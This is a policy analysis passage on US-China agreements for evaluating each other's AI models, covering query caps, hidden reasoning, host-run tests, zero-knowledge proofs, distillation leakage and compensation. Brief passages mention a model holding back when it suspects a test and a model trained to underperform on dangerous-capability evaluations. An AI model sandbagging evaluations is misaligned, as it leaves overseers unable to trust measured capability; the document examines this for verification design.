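The simplest form of shielded access is a cap on queries. This would be attractive if a serious evaluation needed far fewer exchanges than a distillation campaign. Covert distillers got around per-account limits by opening thousands of accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each. Under an agreement, the host would know who the evaluators were and could enforce one limit on their combined queries.

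Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published the number of exchanges (a message to the model and its reply) in its evaluations, but a rough estimate is possible. UK AISI compares models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). If evaluators try each test ten times, they make 700 attempts. A model that only answers a question needs one exchange per attempt, or 700 in total, while one that uses software tools needs a new exchange each time it reads a result and decides what to do next.

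| Assumed kind of test | Exchanges per attempt | Total | Share of DeepSeek's 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 1 | 700 | 0.5% |
| Short tasks with tools | 30 | 21,000 | 14% |
| Long tasks with tools | 200 | 140,000 | 93% |

A cap of 21,000 would permit the first two evaluations and rule out anything on the scale of the three campaigns. It would weaken distillation but not prevent it, since Allouah and colleagues trained their students on only about 5,000 problems. A student trained on 21,000 exchanges would end up about 2.7 times as far from its ceiling as one trained on 150,000, according to Sen and colleagues' curve with *t* at 0.5 and exchanges of equal length.

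Long tasks with tools are the hardest evaluations to allow under a query cap. They test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, and a thorough test might need almost as many exchanges as DeepSeek's whole campaign. Lawfare mentions an attack on Gemini, reported by Google, that used 100,000 queries, and the test would need more than that. A cap high enough for the test would then also allow an attack the size of the one on Gemini.

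Distillation and evaluation differ more in the variety of queries than in the number. A distiller wants answers to many different prompts, while an evaluator can repeat the same 70 tests. An agreement could therefore limit the number of distinct tasks as well as the total number of queries, and count the tokens in the replies so that nobody could get a textbook's worth of text from one exchange. These limits would do a lot to prevent the copying of general skills but much less to protect the skill under test, because evaluators who ran 70 cyber tests with the safeguards off would obtain records of hundreds of attempted attacks, including every one that worked.

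A cap also makes rare abilities easier to miss. If a model can complete an attack once in every 100 attempts, ten attempts have a 10 percent chance of revealing the ability, and 200 attempts have an 87 percent chance. A hostile government could make thousands of attempts, so an ability that evaluators never saw could still be dangerous.

### Answers without traces

A host could let evaluators read the model's answers but not its reasoning. Results on GSM8K suggest that hiding the reasoning could remove most of the training value, but results on MATH suggest that it might remove little. Evaluators could still ask the model to explain its answers, as DeepSeek did, so the host would have to filter explanations too.

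Without traces, evaluators would lose one of their best ways to interpret a failure. A trace may show that the model misunderstood the task, that a tool broke, or that the model suspected a test and held back. Evaluators who couldn't see the trace would mistake all three for a lack of ability and report that the model is safer than it is.

A stricter version would return only a score for each attempt. The pass-or-fail results of 700 attempts fit into 88 bytes, less than a line of text, and nobody can learn to write an exploit from that. DeepSeek did use Claude's grades for training, but Claude was grading other models' work. Scores for the host's model would be safe to release, but an agreement would have to stop evaluators from submitting their own model's answers for grading.

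Scores alone are good evidence only when everyone trusts the test. An evaluator who sees only scores cannot check whether the marking program made a mistake or whether the model nearly succeeded, and cannot follow up a strange result. If the host both runs the model and marks its answers, the evaluator also has to trust the host.

### Tests run by the host or in a joint facility

If the host runs the evaluator's tests and returns the scores, almost no capability leaks, because the model stays with the host. But the evaluator has to reveal its tests to the host, which can train its next model on them, so a private test would be of little use a second time.

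The larger risk is that the host tests a different model, or a weakened version of the right one, which is technically easy. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that companies can give such users shallower reasoning without telling them. The agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but a Chinese government team would have to trust that American companies saw it as an evaluator, not a distiller.

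An honest host might also want to alter answers to reduce the leak. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on GSM8K. Antidistillation sampling, an existing method, steers the teacher away from wording that would help a student most. Their own method, Product-of-Experts, combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a weak student:

p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) · p_student^γ.

Here γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives the better of two words a probability of 80 percent and the weak student gives it 10 percent. With γ at 0.65, the released model chooses the better word 28 percent of the time. The released model therefore produces less of the wording that the student would not have produced by itself, which is the wording the student could learn most from.

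They then let the student respond. An ordinary student learned equally from every answer, while a selective one weighted each answer in proportion to e^(ηv), where *v* is the answer's estimated value and η sets how selective the student is. The selective student therefore learned mostly from the most useful answers. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Selective student |
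|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |

Against the selective student, the defences reduced the leak by only five to seven points. They also lowered the teacher's own score, which an evaluator would want to measure, by five or six points. On these figures, altering answers is a poor form of shielded access, because it reduces accuracy about as much as it reduces leakage.

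Evaluators can check a released model for tampering by sending the same prompts through an ordinary account and comparing the answers. An unreleased model has no public version to compare against, so a test that the host runs by itself does not establish the upper limit of its models' ability.

A joint facility would reduce this problem. Engineers from both sides could load the model onto computers with no outside connection, run the tests together and take away only an agreed report. The evaluators could read every trace and follow up surprising results, but the transcripts would stay in the building. This would prevent bulk distillation while sacrificing less assurance than the other arrangements. People could still leave with some valuable techniques that are short enough to remember, such as telling a model to think step by step.

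The location of the evaluation would be hard to settle. On the host's territory, the evaluators could not be sure nobody had tampered with the computers. On neutral ground, the host would have to send its weights abroad and guard them against theft. Either way, the host would choose which model to provide.

### Proofs of a test result

Cryptography could let the evaluator rely less on trusting the host. The host would first publish a commitment to its model, a short code calculated from the weights that no other set of weights could realistically match. The evaluator would then reveal the tests. The host would run them and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed weights produced the stated score and reveals nothing else about the weights.

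Because the steps happen in this order, the host can't switch to a weaker model after seeing the tests. The evaluator learns the score and can check it without seeing any answers. But the proof takes much more computing than the test itself. A long task with tools would also need a proof covering every step and a way to confirm what the tools did. The method therefore suits short tests with fixed answers better than simulated attacks on a network.

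The proof also leaves the host two ways to mislead the evaluator. The host could commit to its second-best model from the start, or it could train a model to do badly on anything that looks like a test of dangerous skills, in which case the proof would correctly confirm a low score. Fine-tuning might uncover the hidden ability, but it requires the deeper access that the proof was meant to avoid.

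### Separating the signal from the secret

All these arrangements aim to do what *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls separating the compliance signal from the secret. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes about a different kind of agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a set amount of computing power. Monitors checking the declarations might need to see chip inventories and network traffic, from which they could also work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

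Daley wants monitoring to have a property he calls filterability, which means that the technical design should separate the answer to the agreed question from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they are not supposed to see are not enough. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government.

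By this standard, a list of scores is a fairly good form of model access and open-ended questioning is a bad one. Simulated cyber attacks are difficult because a working exploit is both the best proof that a model is dangerous and what the host most needs to keep secret. A program that checks the exploit and then deletes it would provide the proof without revealing the exploit, provided both sides trusted it.

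Daley also warns that as analysis improves, monitoring reveals more secrets as well as more violations. The same tools that detect a forbidden training run can infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, especially when analysts combine the records with satellite images, hiring data and publications. An inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data with future tools.

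The selective student is a small measured example of this. With antidistillation sampling in place, it reached 52 percent while the ordinary student reached 34 percent from the same set of answers, because it used the data better. Evaluators who kept their transcripts could likewise learn more from them each year as methods improved. Better analysis would also help them recognise a weakened model from fewer answers, so a host that objected to it would seem to have something to hide.

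Daley expects these effects to reinforce each other. A state that fears unintended disclosure restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the inspected state more afraid. In 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. A query cap could cause a similar dispute. Even after engineers calculate how many attempts it takes to find an ability that appears once in 100 tries, governments have to decide whether the risk of missing it is acceptable.

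He recommends that experts test monitoring systems together before governments commit to positions, and measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the nuclear test ban worked this way, although they took two decades. Model access may be easier to test. The two countries could try joint facilities, marking programs and query limits on models whose weights are already public, so that a failed safeguard would reveal nothing secret.

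## How much of its lead a leak would cost the leader

Evaluators who learn from a rival's model save their own country time, and the leader needs to know how much time before it can judge what access is worth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a formula that can convert faster learning by the trailing state into months of lead lost. The paper, by an economist at Texas A&M University, is about agreements to pause AI development, but its account of how a follower catches up is also useful for access agreements.

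### A follower that learns from the leader

In the model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month. Diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, *d*, of the capability gap *G*. The follower's progress in a month is therefore

a + dG.

Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide, because the follower has a lot to learn, and it stops when the follower catches up. It runs only from leader to follower, so the follower's discoveries don't add to the leader's progress. If both states got the same rights to examine each other's models, *d* would therefore rise for the trailing state, but the leader would progress no faster.

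Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks at the speed of the follower's progress, so its rate of change is −(a + dG). This means that the quantity G + a/d decays at the constant rate *d*, and after *t* months it is e^(−dt) times its starting value. The follower catches up at the time *T* when the gap reaches zero and only a/d is left:

(G + a/d)e^(−dT) = a/d.

Solving for *T* gives the catch-up time:

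T = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a).

The ratio dG/a is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt. To estimate it, Gan takes a raw lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The raw lead is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its present speed, or G/(a + dG). For catch-up to take twice as long as the raw lead, dG/a must be about 3.9, which makes *d* equal to ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.133 a month.

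These figures mean that each month the follower gains 0.2 months of the leader's normal progress from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. When the leader halts, the gap falls from six months to about 1.9 months in the first half-year. Closing the rest takes another half-year, because by then the follower has little left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slow research.

### What faster diffusion would cost in months

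No study measures the effect of an access agreement on *d*, so the increases in the table are illustrative assumptions. The second column assumes that the leader halts on the day diffusion speeds up. Washington has no plan to halt, so this column is best read as a measure of how secure the lead is. The other columns assume that the leader continues at its normal speed, so the gap settles at a new level where the follower again progresses as fast as the leader.

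| Assumed rise in *d* | Catch-up time if the leader halts at once (months) | Lead if it keeps going (months) | Catch-up time from that lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 100% | 8.2 | 3 | 6 |

A permanent rise in diffusion harms the leader more than the immediate figures show, because it also shrinks the lead. Half of that shrinkage would happen within three to five months.

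A single inspection is probably more like a one-off transfer. Suppose one visit gave the follower two months of progress and diffusion then returned to its old rate. The lead would fall from six months to four, and the catch-up time to 9.7 months. But the follower would then have less to learn from the leader and would advance more slowly, so a leader that kept advancing would regain half of the lost two months in about five months. It would not regain all of the loss if the evaluators had learned something that permanently sped up their own country's research. Raising *a* by 10 percent shortens the catch-up time as much as raising *d* by 10 percent.

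The formula suits gradual leaks of this kind, but not an agreement to hand over a copy of the weights, which would close the gap at once.

The exact figures also depend on the starting assumptions. The AI Futures Project put the raw lead at four to eight months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion accounts for 94 percent of the follower's progress at the low end and 58 percent at the high end. Doubling diffusion would cut the catch-up time to 7.4 and 9.2 months, respectively.

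Gan also calculates the opposite case, in which the leader protects its secrets better, using a fuller version of the model where computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up AI research. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The simple formula would give 16.3 months, so it may also exaggerate the effect of a leak. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, roughly what chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

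### The effect on a pause

Gan then uses the catch-up time to examine how long a mutual pause could last. During the pause, each state stops developing stronger models, continues its safety research and pays for monitoring. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and respond. The gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower's computing power keeps growing, so it would catch up faster after a later breach. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

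A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, and at some point the burden of monitoring outweighs what a state gains from the pause. In the main example, this happens at month 18.9, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. The example assumes that each state would get half of the strategic control over AI if they raced. If the leader would get 55 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to break out. The pause then needs a response time of at least 8.9 months, and the two states can support it only until month 10.8. If the leader would get 60 percent, they can support it only until month 2.9.

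These dates depend on judgments and assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the diffusion rate follows from them. The growth of computing power, the risks of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring are assumptions. So are the values each state puts on survival and on control, and Gan says no evidence guides these two values. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting.

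The more general point about response time holds up better, and it creates a problem for monitoring through model access, which would make cheating easier to detect but leave the leader less time to respond. The game accounts for the money and effort that monitoring takes but not for what monitors learn. If inspections of the leader's models doubled diffusion from the first day of the pause, the simple formula would give the leader 8.2 months to respond, not much more than the 6.9 it needs. If the two states had already allowed such inspections for a year or two before the pause, the leader would have about six months, and the pause could not begin.

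### Techniques that flow to the leader

The trailing state may be better at something, which a single capability scale would hide. Chinese laboratories have had less computing power than American ones and have worked harder to save it. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a congressional testimony, lists several methods that came out of this work. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed forms of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, that use fewer computing resources. Alibaba has pushed the use of less precise numbers to make models smaller. American laboratories also work on efficiency, but Chan regards it as more central to Chinese research.

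The clearest case of an American company building on Chinese work is Cursor, which makes programming tools. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several base models, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on code. For the next stage, Cursor adapted DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training favours the better attempts. Cursor removed two steps from the calculation, one because it favoured answers of certain lengths and the other because it exaggerated trivial differences between attempts. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed the model's origin only after users had spotted references to Kimi. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base.

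Nvidia has adopted multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. The model can use the extra predictions as a draft and check them in one step, which makes it faster. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) credits DeepSeek with finding that this training also makes models modestly better. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites earlier work by other researchers, so the technique isn't purely Chinese. After Nvidia changed the method so that one set of weights makes all the extra predictions, its drafts were usable more often than DeepSeek-R1's.

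There is less evidence about the largest American developers. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, along with models from Google and OpenAI, to train a new closed model. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who testified to a House committee in 2025, said DeepSeek's releases had prompted the American industry to explore more efficient methods. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called some of DeepSeek's engineering genuinely innovative. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, he expected laboratories in both countries to use any of its methods they had not already discovered, but he thought American companies would reach similar costs through their own progress.

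To keep a six-month lead in Gan's model, the leader would have to learn enough to develop AI 8 percent faster if diffusion (*d*) rose by 10 percent, 40 percent faster if it rose by half, and 80 percent faster if it doubled. Amodei wrote that frontier companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much computing power, sometimes twice as much, and very occasionally ten times as much. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the smallest of these improvements would speed up research by about 10 percent and the middle one by about 41 percent. On these assumptions, a single small Chinese technique could make up for a 10 percent rise in diffusion, and a medium-sized one for a 50 percent rise.

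This is probably too favourable to an exchange. If American laboratories would have found the technique themselves within a few months, the benefit ends then, while the extra diffusion lasts as long as the agreement. They could also get many such techniques without an agreement. Cursor, for example, downloaded Kimi K2.5, and Nvidia read DeepSeek's papers. An exchange would add only what Chinese laboratories have kept to themselves, and nobody outside China can confidently estimate its value.

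### Diffusion without an agreement

China also learns from the United States without an agreement, and *d* already includes that learning. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), ideas spread as researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public hints. Laboratories also put more effort into something once another has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

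In Gan's example, these routes and distillation together supply 0.8 months of progress per month. To double *d*, an access agreement would have to supply as much as all of them combined. That seems unlikely for a small team of evaluators who leave with an agreed report, where an increase of 10 percent or less seems more plausible. For grey-box access with many queries and few limits, an increase of 50 percent doesn't seem impossible. These are guesses, but they show why the terms of access matter more than whether there is an agreement.

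There is also reason to doubt that diffusion supplies as much as 80 percent of Chinese progress. In Gan's fuller model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader would match that speed with only 1.7 percent of its computing power, which looks too low a share for China. Epoch AI uses a tenfold gap in computing power as its rough comparison between leading American and Chinese companies, although the gap is wider for some. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the follower would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. Gan tests one case on either side of 32 percent. Diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress in one, with a catch-up time of 9.1 months, and 41 percent in the other, with a catch-up time of 7.6 months.

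If the true share were 55 percent, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of 8.7 months, and doubling diffusion would cut it to 6.7. The leader would therefore have a shorter lead than in Gan's main example, but a leak would also reduce it by less, two months instead of nearly four.

Evidence about DeepSeek's staff supports the same conclusion. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home, and no access agreement would affect that kind of diffusion. But more than half of the 356 had never had an affiliation outside China. Their work may still draw on American papers and models, so the figure does not measure *a*, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek mostly imports its methods.

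A shortage of computing power also limits how quickly a follower can use what it learns. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to find out what works. In Gan's equation, better access closes the gap faster however few chips the follower has, but in practice American export controls would probably reduce the benefit.

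### Whether a lead is decisive

How much each month of lost lead matters depends on what a state can do with a lead, and views on that differ widely. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* traces much of the American policy debate to two assumptions. One is that sudden breakthroughs will give an overwhelming advantage to whoever makes them first, as in the early nuclear age. The other is that progress will be gradual and that adapting to AI will matter more than inventing it.

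Amodei has argued that a brief lead could become a lasting one, because the leading country might use its AI systems to help build better ones. Chan describes several races instead of one, and told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in factories and robots than about reaching human-level AI first. If progress in those areas decides national power, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth much less.

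So far a lead has not reinforced itself in this way. Chinese models have trailed by roughly the same number of months for years, whereas a self-reinforcing lead would have grown. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a steady gap in computing power. It judged that the help companies get from their own models was perhaps noticeable in April 2026, but not yet enough to change the competition. It expected the help to become large enough within a few years, so the steady lag is only moderate evidence about the period an access agreement would cover.

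Even in Gan's model, falling behind for a while might not be fatal. In the pause game, the leader counts as having lost its position once the follower passes it. But if the follower secretly advances from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower overtakes the leader, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. A temporary Chinese lead would therefore be dangerous only if China could use it, for example in a cyber attack, before the United States caught up again.

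Daley explains that two rivals can both want warning of each other's progress if they expect development to continue, do not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and expect the burden of an emergency effort to catch up to outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A leader that does expect a lasting monopoly has no reason to join in mutual monitoring, because warning its rival weakens the advantage it is about to gain, though the rival might welcome the warning for the same reason.

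Gan's leader, by contrast, has more reason to cooperate when its share of control rises to 55 percent, because the game assumes that a pause preserves each side's share. Before monitoring costs, a pause is worth 2.68 to this leader and a race is worth 1.12, in the game's arbitrary units. If a leak reduced its share to 50 percent, the pause would still be worth 2.5. The pause remains valuable because the assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with a pause and 40 percent in a race, and because a pause saves money. An agreement that only opens models for inspection provides neither benefit directly, so Daley's account fits such an agreement better.

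### What the answer does to the price

If a lead is useful but not decisive, a leak harms the leader roughly in proportion to the months lost. A shorter lead might mean less time for American companies to repair their software before a rival can attack it, or fewer months of selling a product that nobody else has. The United States could weigh such losses against the value of what it learned from Chinese models. If diffusion rose by 10 percent, it would lose about half a month of lead.

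If a lead can become decisive, the harm from a leak depends on how long a lead the winner needs. Suppose access sped up diffusion by half and cut the American lead from six months to four. If a lasting advantage required a five-month lead, the leak would deprive the United States of that advantage. The leak would not change the outcome if the requirement were two months, which the United States would still meet, or a year, which it would have missed even without the leak.

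The speed of the transition to superintelligence affects where this threshold lies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls the step from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or more. In a fast transition, four months of lead might be almost as useful as six, so the leaked technique would matter less than the warning Daley describes. In a slow one, neither lead would be enough. Losing two months is most likely to be decisive in a moderate transition. However, real progress is uneven, so a longer lead also helps protect against a lucky breakthrough by the rival.

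A government unsure of the threshold could still roughly estimate how much the leak would matter. If American officials thought there was a 10 percent chance that the necessary lead lay between four and six months, they should value the loss at about a tenth of what a lasting monopoly is worth to them. Officials who put the chance at 1 percent would value it at about a hundredth, even if both groups agreed about how much the evaluators would learn.

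## Whether side payments or linked concessions can balance the exchange

If an exchange of access would leave one state worse off, the other could offer a side payment, which is something of value that makes the deal worth accepting. Or the two states could use issue linkage, which means negotiating access together with another issue, such as trade, so that each gains on one issue what it loses on the other. Economists and political scientists have studied both methods for decades, mostly as they apply to trade and arms.

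### How payments and linkage work

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. Some things, such as a throne, cannot be split, but Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle. States can pay each other money or goods, or make concessions on other issues, which has the same effect as dividing the thing. When they fail to do so, he suspects that domestic politics is the reason.

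In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay model a state deciding how far to go with a policy that leaves it worse off but that another state values. The outcome depends on which state is more powerful if payments are impossible. When the states can make payments and both know how much the policy matters to each side, they choose the policy with the largest joint gain, and power affects only who pays how much. For example, after losing a trade dispute, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year so that it could keep subsidising American cotton farmers.

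The same reasoning applies to depth of access. Suppose a list of test scores from the leader's models costs the leader 1 unit and is worth 3 to the trailing state. Black-box access costs 6 and is worth 7, and a copy of the weights costs 20 and is worth 15. Without compensation, the leader would refuse all three. With payments, the two states would settle on the scores, where the joint gain is largest, at 2. They would not choose the weights, because the leader would lose more than the trailing state would gain.

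Linked concessions can replace a payment when neither side wants to hand over money. Suppose China could relax its controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, at a cost to itself of 4 and a benefit to the United States of 7. Neither country would make its concession without something in return. If China relaxed its controls and the United States opened its models, with black-box access at the values above, the United States would gain 1 and China would gain 3.

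Countries can also use linkage as leverage, using their power over one issue to get their way on others. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known proposals of their day were of this kind. They added that linkage can also rest on mutual interest and help countries complete more agreements that benefit both. According to Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, adding an issue can create a set of terms that both sides would accept, but it can also shrink or destroy one. Adding issues also complicates talks, a drawback that Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, trace to both papers.

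### A worked example, with and without rivalry

Take black-box access, which leaves the leader 6 units worse off and the trailing state 7 units better off. The leader will refuse any payment below 6, and the trailing state will refuse to pay more than 7. Any payment between 6 and 7 leaves both states better off.

This assumes that each state cares only about its own gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that states cannot safely think this way, because no authority above them will protect them from a stronger rival. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that a state will turn down an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more than it is, even if its own gains are large.

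To include relative gains in the example, suppose that each state counts a fraction *k* of the other's net gain as a loss of its own. If the trailing state pays *P*, the leader's net gain is P − 6 and the trailing state's is 7 − P. The leader accepts if

(P − 6) − k(7 − P) ≥ 0,

and the trailing state accepts if

(7 − P) − k(P − 6) ≥ 0.

Solving both for *P* gives the payments that suit both sides:

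(6 + 7k)/(1 + k) ≤ P ≤ (7 + 6k)/(1 + k).

| Fraction of the rival's gain counted as a loss (*k*) | Lowest payment the leader accepts | Highest payment the trailing state makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.75 | 6.43 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The range of workable payments narrows as rivalry grows and shrinks to a single point, 6.5, at *k* = 1. Each state then gains 0.5 but subtracts the other's 0.5, so neither has a reason to make the exchange. For any *k* below 1, some payment works. Compensation therefore partly answers Grieco's objection that one side gains more, since a payment of 6.5 makes the gains equal.

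Rivalry does more damage when the two sides disagree about what access is worth. Suppose the leader believes access is worth 8 to the trailing state, but the trailing state values it at 7. If neither cares about the other's gain (*k* = 0), they can still make a deal, because the leader wants at least 6 and the trailing state will offer up to 7. If *k* is 1, the leader demands 7 and the trailing state offers at most 6.5. In this example the deal fails once *k* exceeds one half. Nobody can yet measure the value of access to within one part in seven, so this is a serious problem for two states that care a lot about each other's gains.

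Grieco also wrote his idea as a formula, V − s(W − V), where *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *s* is its sensitivity to the gap. Lieshout points out that the formula is milder than Grieco's words. If *s* were 0.7, a state that gained 25 while its partner gained 60 would still come out ahead by 0.5, so it would cooperate. Grieco's *s* and the *k* of the example are the same idea on different scales, with k = s/(1 + s). An *s* of 0.7 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.41, and *k* only reaches 1 if *s* is infinite. Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens without a deal. A state that would otherwise be destroyed will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. Similarly, an American government could accept a smaller share of the gains than it otherwise would if it feared that a Chinese model might escape its developer's control.

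Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a preference. On this view, *k*, the weight a state gives to relative gains, depends on whether a rival can turn its gain into a threat. It should be high for a skill in finding software vulnerabilities and low for a method of keeping a model under control. The number of rivals also matters, because a state with several competitors may fall behind the others if it refuses a deal with one. The United States and China, however, have no comparable third rival in frontier AI.

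### Where the joint gain comes from

A payment can only divide a joint gain that already exists. If the leader lost 6 from access and the trailing state gained only 5, the leader would demand more than the trailing state would pay, whatever the value of *k*.

Capability that moves from one rival to the other adds nothing to their combined gain. Suppose a leak shifts 6.5 units of advantage from the leader to the trailing state, and each side also gets assurance worth 0.5 units. The leader ends up 6 units worse off and the trailing state 7 units better off, as in the example, and the joint gain of 1 unit comes entirely from assurance. Without assurance, the only payment to the leader that both would accept is 6.5 units, which returns them to where they started.

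Mutual access could produce some joint gain without assurance. For example, Chinese banks could use an American model to repair their software without harming anyone in the United States. But neither government would open its best models mainly to help the other's banks, so most of the joint gain has to come from assurance. Access could also hurt both states if a leak sped up the race.

A linked concession seems to get around this, because it may be worth more to the state that receives it than to the state that makes it. In the rare-earths example, the rare earths account for 3 of the package's joint gain of 4. But the two states could get those 3 units without opening any models, for instance by trading rare earths for lower tariffs. A generous trade package might also hide a joint loss from access, in which case the states would do better to keep the trade deal and drop the access.

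The pause that Gan models produces a larger joint gain, and the two states could use part of that gain for verification. Access that helped verify such a pause would be much easier to pay for than access alone.

### Who owes whom

The state that gains from the exchange should pay the state that loses, so who pays depends on which of the earlier arguments is right.

| | Trailing state gains | Trailing state loses |
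|---|---|---|
| **Leader gains** | No payment needed | Leader pays, if its gain is larger |
| **Leader loses** | Trailing state pays, if its gain is larger | No payment can help |

If the two sides exchange black-box or deeper access on equal terms, the United States, as the leader, probably loses more, and China should compensate it. Relief from American chip controls, often the first concession people think of when they discuss a bargain with Beijing, would require the United States to make the concession while also bearing most of the exposure. Such relief makes sense only if China is the net loser or gives much more in return. China could be the net loser if access were well shielded. If each side handed over only a list of scores, the United States would reveal little about its techniques while China would reveal how far behind it really is, so Washington might owe China some compensation.

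Both governments have a reason to claim that they are getting the worse of the exchange. Beijing would say that access to American models is worth little to it, and Washington would say that every query is expensive. Kennard and colleagues show that a seller can offer a menu to a buyer who may be understating the value of access. The leader might offer deep access at a high price and shallow access at a low one, and the trailing state's choice would reveal how much it values access. But a buyer who values access highly may be tempted by the cheap version, so the seller has to make that version worse than it would otherwise be and lower the price of the expensive one. A leader that is fairly content without a deal may not offer the cheap version, and talks then fail whenever the trailing state really does place little value on access.

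Side payments usually help states reach a deal, but Kennard and colleagues also find that the option of paying sometimes makes negotiations more likely to fail, when a state does not know how well its rival would do without a deal.

### What the two states could pay with

In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) complain that American experts tend to list what other states should limit and say little about what Washington would offer. They want the United States to consider deals with different terms for each side. The table compares six possible forms of compensation.

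| Currency | Direction | Can the giver withdraw it? | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper access to the trailing state's models | China to US | Future access yes, past findings no | Favours the US, mainly by exposing Chinese weaknesses |
| Inspection of the trailing state's data centres | China to US | Future visits yes, past findings no | Favours the US, possibly by a lot |
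| Curbs on distillation | China to US | Yes, and in secret | Favours the US by slowing diffusion |
| Rare earths and tariffs | Rare earths from China, tariff cuts from either side | Yes, quickly | Small for most tariffs, larger for rare earths |
| Chip exports | US to China | Future sales yes, delivered chips no | Strongly favours China |
| Shared safety research | Mostly US to China | No | Small if the two sides choose the methods carefully |

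China could bring the exchange closer to equal value by giving deeper access than it receives. It might open the weights of its unreleased models on its own premises, while the United States offered only supervised tests. Officials could compare the two contributions directly, since both would be measured by what evaluators learn. But China has fewer techniques that American laboratories lack, and deeper access cannot make up for that. The United States would mostly gain extra assurance, which is worth little if Beijing shows a weaker model than its best.

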